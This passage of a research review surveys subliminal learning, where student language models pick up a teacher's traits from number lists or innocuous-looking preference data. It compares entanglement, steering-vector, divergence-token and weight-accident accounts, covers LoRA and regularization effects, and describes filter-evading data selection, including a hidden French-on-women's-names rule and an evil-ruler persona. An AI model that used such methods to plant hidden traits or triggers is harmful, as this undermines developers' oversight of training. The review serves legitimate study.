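so that the first direction is steep, the second is flat, and most of the trait lies in the flat one. The first step is ηFD = (1, 0.03). Its inner product with D is 1.09, positive as the theorem requires, but it misses nearly all of the second component. Each later step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, ηλ, where λ is the entry of F for that direction. In the steep direction this fraction is 1, so one step is enough. In the flat direction it is 0.01, and after k steps the student has 3(1 − 0.99ᵏ).

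| Steps | Student's vector | Cosine with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.03) | 0.34 |
| 10 | (1.00, 0.29) | 0.57 |
| 100 | (1.00, 1.90) | 0.99 |

Long training in effect multiplies the first signal, FD, by the inverse of F. With soft labels, it has no other effect. Hard labels also introduce sampling noise. If the draws are independent, N of them add an error to the gradient with a variance of about F/N, which is 10/N in the steep direction and 0.1/N in the flat one. Multiplying by the inverse of F also divides this error by λ, and therefore its variance by λ². In the fully trained student, the variance is 0.1/N in the steep direction and 10/N in the flat one.

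With N = 10, the noise in the flat direction has a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is 3. Stopping early now reduces the expected error, because the noise hasn't yet grown to its full size. The expected error in the flat direction is smallest after about 230 steps with ten labels and about 450 with a hundred. Repeating the same labels can't help, because their error is the same on every pass.

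The real models behaved much like the example. At the first step, hard and soft labels gave nearly the same direction, which was poorly aligned with D. Their results diverged after that. With soft labels on just 500 number sequences, the Qwen student eventually recovered 99% of the teacher's vector in the steepest group of directions and 77% in the flattest. Students trained on hard labels stayed well short of D, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

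On 500 sequences with hard labels, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates, and by update 1,000 it was 2.8 times that of a student that had learned nothing. With 1,000 sequences, the best stopping point moved to 190 updates, and further doublings of the data moved it to 330, 560 and 880. Chen and colleagues also found that adding hard-labelled data by drawing new replies to the same 500 prompts worked as well as writing new prompts. If small datasets simply lacked information about the trait, new prompts should have worked better, and soft labels shouldn't have fixed the problem with the small dataset.

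### From small networks to language models

The usual owl experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The teacher is the student's own model with a system prompt, so the two have identical weights and D is zero. The algebra can be repaired by replacing D with D′, a weight change that reproduces the difference in their outputs as closely as a small change can. The student's first step is then ηJᵀJD′. But nothing guarantees that a model that moves along D′ will name owls when asked about animals. For that to happen, the weight change that best imitates the owl prompt on number lists would also have to imitate it on questions about animals. That is a fact about trained language models that no theorem about gradients can establish.

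This also matters for the noisy inverse account, which is based on a teacher with a single fixed vector. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of such teachers learn to imitate the vector at the layer where the teacher had it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match, although they acquired the preference at least as well. An attempt to train a single vector on a prompted teacher's numbers also failed. Blank and colleagues take a different view of prompted teachers and explain subliminal learning in language models through steering vectors, but they don't extend this explanation to the digit network. When they let a student in that network change only its bias terms, which amounts to adding a fixed vector at each layer, its accuracy stayed near 10%. The digit and owl experiments are both called subliminal learning, but they may have less in common than the name suggests.

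Some evidence from language models supports the theorem. In Pythia, transfer between copies of the same model is far stronger than transfer between different models, as we would expect if students were pulled towards nearby teachers. But this pull doesn't explain why there is weak transfer between different models, or why transfer is also weak between copies saved early in pre-training, where teacher and student start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues made teachers from each of 13 saved copies of a model, then trained students from the same 13 copies on numbers the teachers generated. They gave each copy one score as a teacher and another as a student. Multiplying the teacher's score by the student's, with a correction for how close together the two copies were in pre-training, described almost all of the results. If shared weights were the main factor, closeness should have mattered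 more.

Madl found a case in which the student and teacher don't need to start from the same weights. In Pythia 410M and Qwen3.5 0.8B, a teacher gave one word a raised probability, and Madl left that word out of the student's loss. The student's probability for it still rose from almost nothing to between 0.5 and 0.6. The preference passed through related words, which have similar directions in a model's output matrix. Separately trained models arrive at similar arrangements of these directions. The cosine that predicted digit reading so well can't predict this kind of transfer.

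The same finding counts against Li and colleagues' extension of the kernel analysis to language models. They argue that a language model's vocabulary is so large that it acts like an unlimited supply of auxiliary outputs and passes on every direction equally. That would follow if the output matrix were random, but a trained one isn't. From experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, they conclude that unstructured inputs reach more of the network, as noise does in the digit experiment. Students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 91% of answers after training on its number lists, 63% after training on its replies to random words, and 34% after training on its replies to medical questions. These results are suggestive at best, because the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, and a lack of variety could explain the low figure equally well.

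The advantage of soft labels seems the most likely of these results to hold more widely. Tang and colleagues saw it in LoRA students of a small Pythia model, where a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. But this was on-policy distillation, where much of the transfer seems to come from the teacher's probabilities for the animals' names. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the student seeing the animal's probability at every position, rather than from the absence of sampling noise. The soft labels in Chen and colleagues' experiment also covered the whole vocabulary.

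In ordinary fine-tuning, D has millions or billions of components instead of a few thousand, and F may change a great deal during training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of misaligned teachers, reports that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data determines its magnitude, which roughly matches the separate roles of D and F. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that LoRA at any rank and full fine-tuning can both transmit a trait if the learning rate is well chosen and there is enough data. Chen and colleagues expect that students trained in these ways may change in larger and less linear ways than a single vector does, and they leave open whether amplified label noise also explains how much data these students need.

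## What carries the trait in the data and in the model?

A teacher model can pass a preference for owls to a student through number lists only if the system prompt changes which numbers the teacher writes, training on those numbers changes the student, and that change affects the student's answers about animals. The theorem about models with a shared initialization covers only part of the second step, and it would hold for any trait and any text. Researchers have since looked for the trait's carrier in particular number tokens, a few positions in the text, the activations of both models, and chance features of their weights.

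### Numbers tied to animals

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed an early account, token entanglement, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but each row has only a few thousand entries, so the rows can't all be at right angles. Zur and colleagues call two tokens entangled if their rows point partly the same way, so that a change that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

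To find entangled numbers, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B a system prompt telling it to like owls and asked for its favourite animal. The most likely answer was "owl", but among the less likely answers they looked for numbers whose probability had also risen, and found "087". In their explanation of subliminal learning, a teacher that likes owls gives "owl" a slightly higher probability even while it writes numbers. This also raises the probability of "087", so it appears a little more often in the number lists. The student learns to give "087" a higher probability, which raises the probability of "owl" too.

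If this is right, a number alone might produce the preference, without any training. Zur and colleagues told the model in its system prompt to love the number 087, and "owl" went from a probability of 1% to one of the five most likely answers. With "You love the number 23", the preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and some animals worked with both methods and some with neither. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in lists from that animal's teacher than in lists from other teachers. When the team stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, which should exclude many entangled numbers, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

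These results show that some numbers and animals are linked, but they don't show that the link is in the output matrix. A number in the system prompt passes through every layer, and any layer could connect it to cats. The team didn't report the angle between the rows for "owl" and "087". The shortage of dimensions is also a weak reason to expect a large overlap, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

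Another experiment challenges the account more directly. Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, and subliminal learning persisted, according to Blank and colleagues. Blank and colleagues also object that a student that has learned to prefer cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which it should sometimes do if training had simply made the word "cat" more likely.

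The best evidence for entanglement comes from Madl, whose student models learned a preference for a word that had been left out of the loss. In Pythia 410M, Madl removed from that word's output row whatever it shared with the rows of its nearest neighbours. The word's probability fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001, while the model's predictions on neutral text stayed the same. Removing an equally large random part of the row had no effect. In a separate test, Madl left the row intact and excluded the word's nearest neighbours from the loss, as well as the word itself. This cut the transfer from 0.49 to 0.03, while excluding the same number of random words of similar frequency had no effect. Finally, without any teacher that had the trait, a student that learned to give extra probability to the neighbours gave the word itself a probability of 0.13, compared with at most 0.0002 when the extra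 probability went to random words.

But unlike "087", the neighbours in these experiments are related in meaning to the trait word. The nearest neighbours of "seven" include "eight" and "nine", and those of "owl" include "eagle". Madl also ran a version with number lists, but the trait was a favourite number, and 36 of that number's 40 nearest neighbours were other number tokens. Even so, the student's probability for the number rose only from 0.00015 to 0.017. Madl concludes that entanglement is present in number lists, but does not claim that it is the main carrier of preferences there. So entanglement can carry a trait when the data contains related words, but the evidence that it carries a preference for owls through numbers is weak.

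Some traits seem to depend very little on the output matrix. Madl trained a Gemma 3 1B teacher to agree with users' claims even when they were false, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities with words such as "yes" and "wrong" left out of the loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Excluding the neighbours of those words as well lowered this only to 59%. Madl then swapped parts between the student and the original model. The student's inner layers kept the behaviour when combined with the original output matrix, but the original inner layers showed almost none of it when combined with the student's output matrix. The prompts in this experiment contained users' claims, so the data was related to the trait, unlike the number lists used to pass on a preference for owls.

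### A few decisive positions

Schrodi and colleagues propose that divergence tokens, rather than entangled ones, carry the trait. A divergence token is a position in the data where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Suppose a teacher that loves owls and a teacher that loves cats both continue the list "817, 53, 29". Both write a comma, then perhaps the same next number, then another comma. At a later position, the owl teacher's most likely token is "4" and the cat teacher's is "7". The lists are identical until then, so a student would learn the same thing from either.

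According to Hadley and Gultepe, Schrodi and colleagues found that a small fraction of tokens in the dataset supplies most of the signal. They also found that transfer still occurs when the teacher always picks its most likely token, so it doesn't depend on random sampling. This counts against the version of entanglement in which rare numbers such as "087" are occasionally sampled into the data because their probability is slightly raised.

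These positions are important partly by construction. If two teachers always write their most likely token and never diverge, they produce identical datasets, and no student could learn a preference for owls from one and for cats from the other. Schrodi and colleagues needed experiments to show that so few positions matter. Blank and colleagues object that this account locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain the transfer. In the example above, it doesn't explain why learning to write "4" instead of "7" should make a model name owls.

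### One direction in the residual stream

Blank and colleagues try to fill that gap with two vectors. One records what the system prompt does to the teacher, and the other records what training does to the student:

v_teacher = average over x of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = average over x of [ h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here x is a request for numbers, h is the original model's residual stream at some layer, and h′ is the student's residual stream at the same layer. Both terms of v_student use the neutral prompt, so the difference between them comes only from training. The team claims that the student learns a vector close to v_teacher, and that this vector accounts for most of its tendency to name cats. They call this steering vector distillation.

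The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily as students trained, but it stayed near 0.1 for a student whose teacher had no trait. Some similarity is expected between the vectors for any two traits because all the vectors come from requests for numbers, so the team subtracted the part shared across traits. The remainder of each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was typically nearly perpendicular to the others.

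Such a match could be a side effect, so the team intervened on both models. They kept a teacher's system prompt but removed v_teacher from its activations while it wrote numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When the team instead dropped the system prompt and added v_teacher to the original model, the resulting numbers did transmit the trait.

Replacing the component of the student's activations along v_student with its value in the original model, a gentler change than setting it to zero, removed over half of the trait. Adding v_student to the original model, without any training, made the model express the trait more often. The vectors also mattered when the carrier was code or paraphrased text, and when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned teacher, the student named cats only 19.2% of the time. Adding v_student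 to the original model reproduced 58% of that preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

This suggests how numbers can carry a preference for cats. Adding a vector to a model's activations has some effects that make sense, such as more talk about cats, and others that are peculiar to that model's weights, such as slight changes in the numbers it generates. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the altered numbers. One good way for the student to reproduce those numbers is to add the same vector to its own activations, which also makes it talk more about cats.

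If that is how it works, the vector needn't represent a recognisable trait. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too. A recognisable trait passed to the student only when the vector could already produce that trait in the original model. The account would also explain why transfer fails between different models, since the same idea would produce different numbers in a model with other weights. When the team steered OLMo 3 7B with its own vector for a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen2.5 7B teacher with that trait had written. Qwen2.5 7B students of a teacher that favoured cats named cats in 67.7% of answers, up from 2%. When Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes trained on the same numbers, their rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

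The paper doesn't claim that the vector fully explains the preference. In Qwen, adding v_student didn't recover all of the preference that training produced, and removing the vector didn't eliminate all of that preference. The paper also describes its data as limited, and the results for Qwen were less clear after ten passes through the data than after two.

Two further reasons call for caution about the idea of a single vector. First, the team chose the layer and strength separately for different tests, and in many of them added or removed the vector in every layer. Second, adding v_teacher where the reply begins improved the original model's predictions of the teacher's numbers by about 32% as much as the real system prompt did. So most of the prompt's influence on the numbers lies outside the vector, at least at the strength and position they used. This is compatible with the ablation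 result if the rest of the influence has little to do with cats.

### Accidents in the weights

Much of this account depends on effects that are peculiar to one model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether such effects matter by adding more of them. They changed every entry of a weight matrix W by a random amount:

W ← W + σ · std(W) · ε

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries and ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They set σ to 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, about as much as the models could take while still following instructions, and left Llama's attention weights alone. The same noisy copy served as teacher and student.

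The link between an animal and certain numbers could be meaningful, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives, or accidental. Noise should drown out meaningful links and create more accidental ones. With noise added, subliminal learning became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, over ten random seeds. The noise alone had barely changed which animals the models preferred.

This is good evidence that accidental links can transmit traits, but weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary models without added noise. The noise might simply have made the models easier to change by fine-tuning, whatever the data. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they ran only one version of the test and that the causal role of noise in the original models isn't certain. They mention giving the teacher and student different noise as a possible variant. If the trait is carried by accidental links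 that the two models share, the boost should disappear in that variant.

*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, a blog post about work in progress, proposes that the accidents come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Its main example is a very small network that has to reproduce 20 input features using only 5 hidden dimensions. A student learned to imitate the teacher on all but one feature, which was left out of the loss. The student recovered the missing feature almost completely when the teacher represented many overlapping features, but learned nothing about it when the teacher represented only five features, without overlap.

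Measurements in Gemma 2 9B were less conclusive. Numbers from teacher models that favored an animal activated more features than ordinary numbers did, but few of the extra features were related to animals. A vector built from the numbers didn't resemble a vector for liking animals either.

### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Blank and colleagues found a steering vector in students of prompted teachers, and Hadley and Gultepe found none. They looked for different vectors, which explains part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe asked the model to "Tell me about" each of 55 animals, then subtracted the average activations over all the animals from those for cats. The resulting vector represents cats as a subject of conversation. Blank and colleagues used the change in activations that a prompt about loving cats causes while the model is preparing to write numbers. A student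 could learn this change without learning the conversational vector, and the comparison in Gemma 2 9B suggests that the two can be quite different.

The choice of models may also matter. Hadley and Gultepe used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Blank and colleagues ran most of their interventions on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. But Blank and colleagues also found a steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B students, though there the carrier was paraphrased text rather than numbers.

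Neither point explains why Hadley and Gultepe failed to transfer the preference when they trained a single vector on a prompted teacher's numbers. They froze the student's weights and trained a vector added after one layer, so the test didn't depend on choosing a vector beforehand. The same method transferred the preference better than LoRA when the numbers came from a steered teacher. If the student's task is mainly to learn a vector, training only a vector should have worked at least a little with the prompted teacher too.

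Their plausible explanation is that one vector in one layer may not be able to imitate all the effects of a system prompt, which changes the activations at every layer and also the attention patterns. This could explain at most part of why Blank and colleagues succeeded. They often intervened in every layer, but in some of their Qwen experiments adding v_student to one layer was enough to produce the trait.

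Both results could also be correct for another reason. Blank and colleagues obtained v_student by averaging the changes that LoRA training had made throughout the network. A vector can summarise those changes well even if gradient descent would not find it when training only a vector. Training a vector on a prompted Qwen teacher's numbers would test this, but neither team reports doing so. For now, there is strong evidence that one direction produces much of the trait in a trained student, but weaker evidence that the student acquires the trait by learning that direction.

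### Transfer between related traits

Zhao and Zhong tested several of these accounts against the same data. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they measured

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ P_after(z′) / P_before(z′) ]

where the two probabilities are the student's before and after training. With 30 colours, this gives a table of 900 numbers, of which only 30 concern the teacher's own trait. They made similar tables for cities, animals and trees.

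Zhao and Zhong sorted the traits into groups, such as shades of red or regions of the world. Transfer was stronger within groups than between them in all 30 conditions they tested. The pattern was also similar in five models. Between pairs of models, the median correlation of the transfers between groups was 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colours.

This is hard to reconcile with part of Hadley and Gultepe's account. They compare the teacher to a random network that turns prompts into datasets, and conclude that a prompt about tigers and one about lions needn't produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong found that traits with similar effects on the numbers also tended to transfer to each other. The links between traits and numbers can still be accidental. If similar prompts correspond to similar vectors, and the vectors affect the numbers in a roughly linear way, then most of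 any accidental link between tigers and certain numbers will also hold for lions.

Zhao and Zhong then computed several measures for each pair of traits and checked how well each matched the transfer table. The figures below cover four kinds of trait and three training set-ups, all with Qwen2.5 7B.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Effect on the answer of adding the teacher's prompt vector to the original model | 0.35 to 0.81 |
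| Similarity of the prompt vector to a vector trained to produce the answer | 0.28 to 0.81 |
| Similarity of the two traits' effects on the carrier's probabilities | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Three measures based on entangled tokens | −0.13 to 0.44 |

The prompt vectors here are closely related to v_teacher, so the table favours the steering account over entanglement. Entanglement-based measures did better when each carrier item was a single token. Two-digit numbers are two tokens in Qwen, which may have put entanglement at a disadvantage. Zhao and Zhong stress that these are correlations and that only interventions could show which signal causes the transfer.

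They also followed the students during training. After 43 steps, blue, the original model's usual favourite colour, had become less likely for students of 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had become more likely. Differences between students of different teachers emerged later. In a student of a teacher that loved vermilion, the probabilities of "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "vermilion" at first rose about equally. By the end, the probability of "red" had risen by a factor of roughly 50,000 compared with a control student, and that of "vermilion" by a factor of only 1.2. The student had acquired something closer to a preference for red things than to its teacher's preference for vermilion.

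### Traits in ordinary preference data

In the experiments so far, a biased teacher wrote the data or a biased judge ranked numbers written for the experiment. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues showed in 2026 that data written for other purposes can also carry a trait, if someone selects the right part of it. Their method is logit-linear selection, which an ICML abstract presents as a general mechanism for hidden effects in datasets.

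The starting point is an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt p has a chosen answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. The developer writes a system prompt s for the desired trait, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, and gives each pair the score

w = [ log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p) ] − [ log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p) ]

The score is positive if the system prompt makes the model favour the chosen answer more strongly than it otherwise would. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them with no system prompt. Magistrali and colleagues used the same kind of score for their cat-loving judge, but applied it to number lists that a model had just written.

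Syla and Li explain that the researchers removed pairs directly related to the trait and used only English data for the Spanish experiment. A conference poster by the team reports that the student replied in Spanish anyway. Other students acquired a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The selected data also worked on students from different model families than the model that computed the scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* confirms that training on such a selection strengthens the trait more than training on a random part of the same dataset.

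The theory behind the method treats prompts and answers as vectors. Its main assumption is that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

where φ(s) is a vector for the system prompt and ψ(p, r) is a vector for the ordinary prompt and its answer, each with about 10,000 dimensions. With an empty system prompt written as ∅, the effect of s is the vector v = φ(s) − φ(∅). The score w is then approximately the inner product of v with ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻). It measures how far a pair leans in the direction of the trait. Fine-tuning mainly moves φ(∅), and it moves it in the direction of the data's total lean.

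Almost every pair leans slightly towards Spanish or away from it, and many slight leans can add up to a strong one even if no single pair looks Spanish. Suppose the leans in a large dataset have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The leans of 10,000 pairs drawn at random nearly cancel, with a total of around 100 in one direction or the other. If the 10,000 pairs are drawn only from those that lean towards Spanish, the total is about 8,000.

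Syla and Li apply the same reasoning to number lists. A reply r from an owl-loving teacher tends to be more likely under the owl prompt than without it, because the teacher wrote it under that prompt. The average of log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) over such replies is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is never negative. So sampling from the teacher is enough to select lists that lean slightly towards owls on average.

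The theory also assumes that the vectors ψ(p, r) are roughly the same in different models. That fits the selected preference data, which transfers between model families, but not the number lists, which rarely work well between different models. In a summary of the original study, Anthropic reports one exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably come from the same checkpoint. Perhaps different models represent ordinary answers similarly but arbitrary numbers differently. It's also possible that the filter missed traces of the trait in the tone or subject of the selected answers, and that other models learn from these traces.

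### Random numbers without a teacher

In November 2026, Long and Paulo removed the teacher. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 20,000 replies made of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much training on each number in each reply raised or lowered the model's likelihood of naming elephants. They then trained a fresh student on the same replies but left out of the loss the 27% of numbers that lowered this likelihood most. The student named elephants in 80% of its answers, up from 17% for the original model. The same procedure raised cats from 2% to 54%. Leaving out numbers chosen at random had little effect, and leaving out the numbers that favoured an animal made it almost disappear from the answers. Animals that the original model rarely named, such as snakes, rose to only 6–8%.

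The experiment resembles logit-linear selection, except that it uses gradients instead of a system prompt to decide which data to keep. It shows that the links between numbers and animals are already in the model being trained and don't have to come from a biased teacher. Any process that picks the right numbers can exploit them. Since the most effective numbers vary even between models trained by the same recipe, the links are probably accidents of training, as the noise experiment also suggests.

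Long and Paulo also checked whether a few special numbers were responsible, as the work on divergence tokens might suggest. They ranked all the numbers by their estimated push toward elephants and left out a different tenth each time. The share of answers naming elephants rose steadily from 1% when they left out the top tenth to 50% when they left out the bottom tenth, so the signal was spread across the whole ranking. This doesn't directly contradict Schrodi and colleagues, because random numbers don't come from teachers that could diverge, but it shows that a trait can pass through many weak pushes as well as through a few strong ones.

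Long and Paulo calculated these estimates on a student that had already trained on all the random numbers. When they used the original model instead, leaving out the numbers estimated to make elephant answers more likely still cut the share of those answers to between 1% and 12%. But leaving out the numbers estimated to make them less likely raised the share only to between 25% and 28%. This difference remains unexplained, though some of the relevant links may form during training.

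### Which accounts compete?

Several of these accounts can be true at once, because they describe different stages of the transfer. A system prompt may move the teacher's activations along a vector. This movement slightly changes the numbers the teacher generates, partly through accidents of its weights, and the differences appear at divergence tokens. Training on these tokens moves the student in a similar direction. The log-linear score measures how far a piece of data leans in that direction, using only the model's output probabilities.

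Even the entanglement and steering-vector accounts are compatible in some cases. When Madl left a word out of the loss, a single direction in the student's activations accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much different tokens' scores rose. The output matrix then determined which words this direction favoured. Madl regards the two accounts as two views of one mechanism, and thinks the carrier depends on the trait and the experimental setup.

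Other disagreements are real. Zur and colleagues' explanation requires particular numbers to be entangled with particular animals, but Schrodi and colleagues found transfer without such numbers. Blank and colleagues hold that students of prompted teachers mainly learn a vector, but Hadley and Gultepe couldn't instill the preference by training a vector on such a teacher's numbers. If the representations behind logit-linear selection are the same in every model, number lists should transfer traits between models far more easily than they do.

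## Does subliminal learning depend on the training settings?

Most of the language-model experiments so far trained students with LoRA and Adam on at most a few tens of thousands of number lists. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. The same month, Blank and colleagues reported that full fine-tuning failed to pass on a preference in three models, and that plain gradient descent failed too. If these results held in general, they would be hard to reconcile with the theory, because the theorem about shared starting weights gives no reason to expect more drift from a student that can move in only a few directions than from one that can change all its weights.

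### A rise and fall with rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B students for three passes over 10,000 number lists, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Untrained model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
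| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

The effect peaked at different ranks for different animals, except dolphins, which showed no effect at any rank. Under full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared for every animal. Nief and colleagues suggested that the natural way to learn the task is to memorise the teacher's distribution of digits. On this view, the preference is a second, less natural solution that training reaches only at some ranks.

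### One learning rate for every rank

All of these students had the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a LoRA constant α equal to the rank. That combination puts low ranks at a disadvantage. B starts at zero, and Adam's first step moves each of its entries by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. With α/r equal to 1, each coordinate of the layer's output then changes, for a single input x, by about

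η ( |a₁·x| + |a₂·x| + … + |aᵣ·x| )

where aᵢ is the i-th row of A. The sum has r terms of similar size, so at the same learning rate a rank-256 adapter begins by moving the output roughly 256 times as far as a rank-1 adapter. Real batches mix many inputs, and later steps complicate the picture, but low ranks clearly need a larger learning rate. A fixed α would largely cancel the difference, because α/r shrinks as the sum grows.

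In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rise and fall in transfer as rank increased, using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank and discarded any rate at which the student stopped writing coherent text, the rise disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred best. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Transfer also fell as rank increased for owls, dogs and dolphins.

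So the weak results at low rank came from the learning rate. At high rank and under full fine-tuning, the results stayed weak at every learning rate tested with this amount of data.

### More lists or more passes

With 10,000 lists, students with a LoRA rank of 32 or higher barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, transfer was strong and nearly equal at every rank tested, and full fine-tuning also worked. The preference for dogs required more lists. Students at every LoRA rank acquired it from 250,000, but fully fine-tuned students did so only with 1 million.

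A larger dataset also means more training steps, so Feng and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists, which takes about 6,000 steps. Students with higher ranks still named cats less often than students trained for two passes over 25,800 lists, which takes about 780 steps. Within a few passes over the 10,000 lists, the students could reproduce them exactly and had stopped improving on new lists, though their preference for cats kept rising slowly.

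The repeated lists came from a flawed dataset that Blank and colleagues had released. The code that generated it used the same random seed for all of its roughly 30,000 requests, so the model began every reply from the same random state. As a result, the first numbers of the replies bunched together. Their entropy was 6.7 bits, equivalent to about 100 equally likely numbers, while fresh data had 9.6 bits, equivalent to nearly 800. This lack of variety could exaggerate the benefit of new lists, but when the team repeated the experiment on 10,000 fresh lists, the high ranks again acquired the preference only weakly.

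How many lists a student needs also depends on the teacher. With the steered teachers of *Subliminal Steering*, full fine-tuning on just 10,000 lists passed on animal preferences. Feng and colleagues repeated this and found that transfer stayed flat from LoRA rank 1 to 256. Under full fine-tuning, it was somewhat lower for owls and cats and about equal for dogs. Blank and colleagues' students also picked up styles such as pirate speech from steered teachers under full fine-tuning, though less often than under LoRA. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't in itself block transfer, but transfer then seems to need either a cleaner signal or many more examples of a faint one.

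More data weakens the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few per cent afterwards. Qwen students trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of answers.

### Why would restricting the student help?

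Feng and colleagues regard low rank as one kind of regularization, a general term for anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too freely. If they are right, other restrictions should strengthen the preference too. They tested a penalty that shrinks every entry θ of A and B a little after each training step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

where λ sets its strength. On 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student without the penalty never named cats. With a well-chosen λ it did so in 78% of answers, more than an unpenalised rank-8 student (62%). The penalty had also squeezed the student's changes almost entirely into one direction in each weight matrix. When the team deleted everything except that direction, the student still named cats 72% of the time.

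Their explanation is that the preference is a simpler change to the model than memorising the lists. A student can fit a small dataset by memorising each list, but every new list adds to what it must memorise. A single shift towards cats makes all the lists slightly more likely, however many there are. Restricting the student or adding lists therefore favours the shift. This fits the steering-vector account well. It also fits Nief and colleagues' finding that, below rank 64, the strongest direction in a student's adapter was enough to produce most of the preference.

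The account also predicts that a complicated trait should need a higher rank, and there is some evidence for this. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 9B teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students learned from its probabilities on number lists. Transfer was highest at ranks 3 to 8, lower at ranks 1 and 2, and lower again from rank 32 upwards. This rise and fall appeared even with tuned learning rates. The teacher's own adapter needed about three directions to produce the full effect, which roughly matches the rank where the peak begins. But there was only one such teacher, and its adapter had rank 8, so the peak may reflect how the team built the teacher rather than how complicated the rule is.

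Full fine-tuning failed on the French rule at every learning rate tested, although those students matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. This is hard to explain by noise alone. Chen and colleagues' account, in which training amplifies the noise in hard labels, could explain why penalties and extra lists help with cats, but it can't explain the failure with French, because those students had soft labels.

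A successful student's change doesn't have to be simple either. Feng and colleagues fully fine-tuned a student on a million lists, and it named owls in 86% of answers, yet its changes were spread over nearly 2,000 directions per matrix. Keeping only the strongest eight directions reduced the rate to 19%, but scaling those eight up to the size of the whole change brought it back to 86%. The simplicity explanation remains a hypothesis, and testing it properly would require a measure of how complicated a trait is for a given model.

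### A reversal that did not last

Feng also found in the July post that transfer rose with rank when students learned a preference for owls through DPO, on ordinary preference pairs selected with the log-linear score. This was the opposite of the trend with number lists, and Feng could not explain it.

The November paper did not find this reversal, though it used the same student (OLMo 2 1B), the same trait (a love of owls), and one of the same datasets (the top 5% of pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites). Wherever the preference transferred, it transferred more strongly with low LoRA ranks than with full fine-tuning. As rank increased, transfer fell for some datasets and stayed roughly flat for others.

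The team had changed two parts of its procedure since the post, and either change could have produced the difference. It used ten story prompts instead of one, and it accepted students if 90% of their stories were coherent, instead of requiring all of them to be. The looser coherence requirement allows higher learning rates, perhaps more so at some ranks than at others. The best learning rates for the Stack Exchange data at ranks 1 and 32 are also at the edge of the range the team searched, so a wider search could change the curve.

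The DPO constant β, which limits how far the student drifts, had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference for owls at every rank, as the regularization account predicts. Raising it further to 0.64 reversed some or all of that gain, although the students kept getting better at ranking pairs they hadn't seen. Too much restriction can apparently suppress the preference as well.

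### The word "Qwen"

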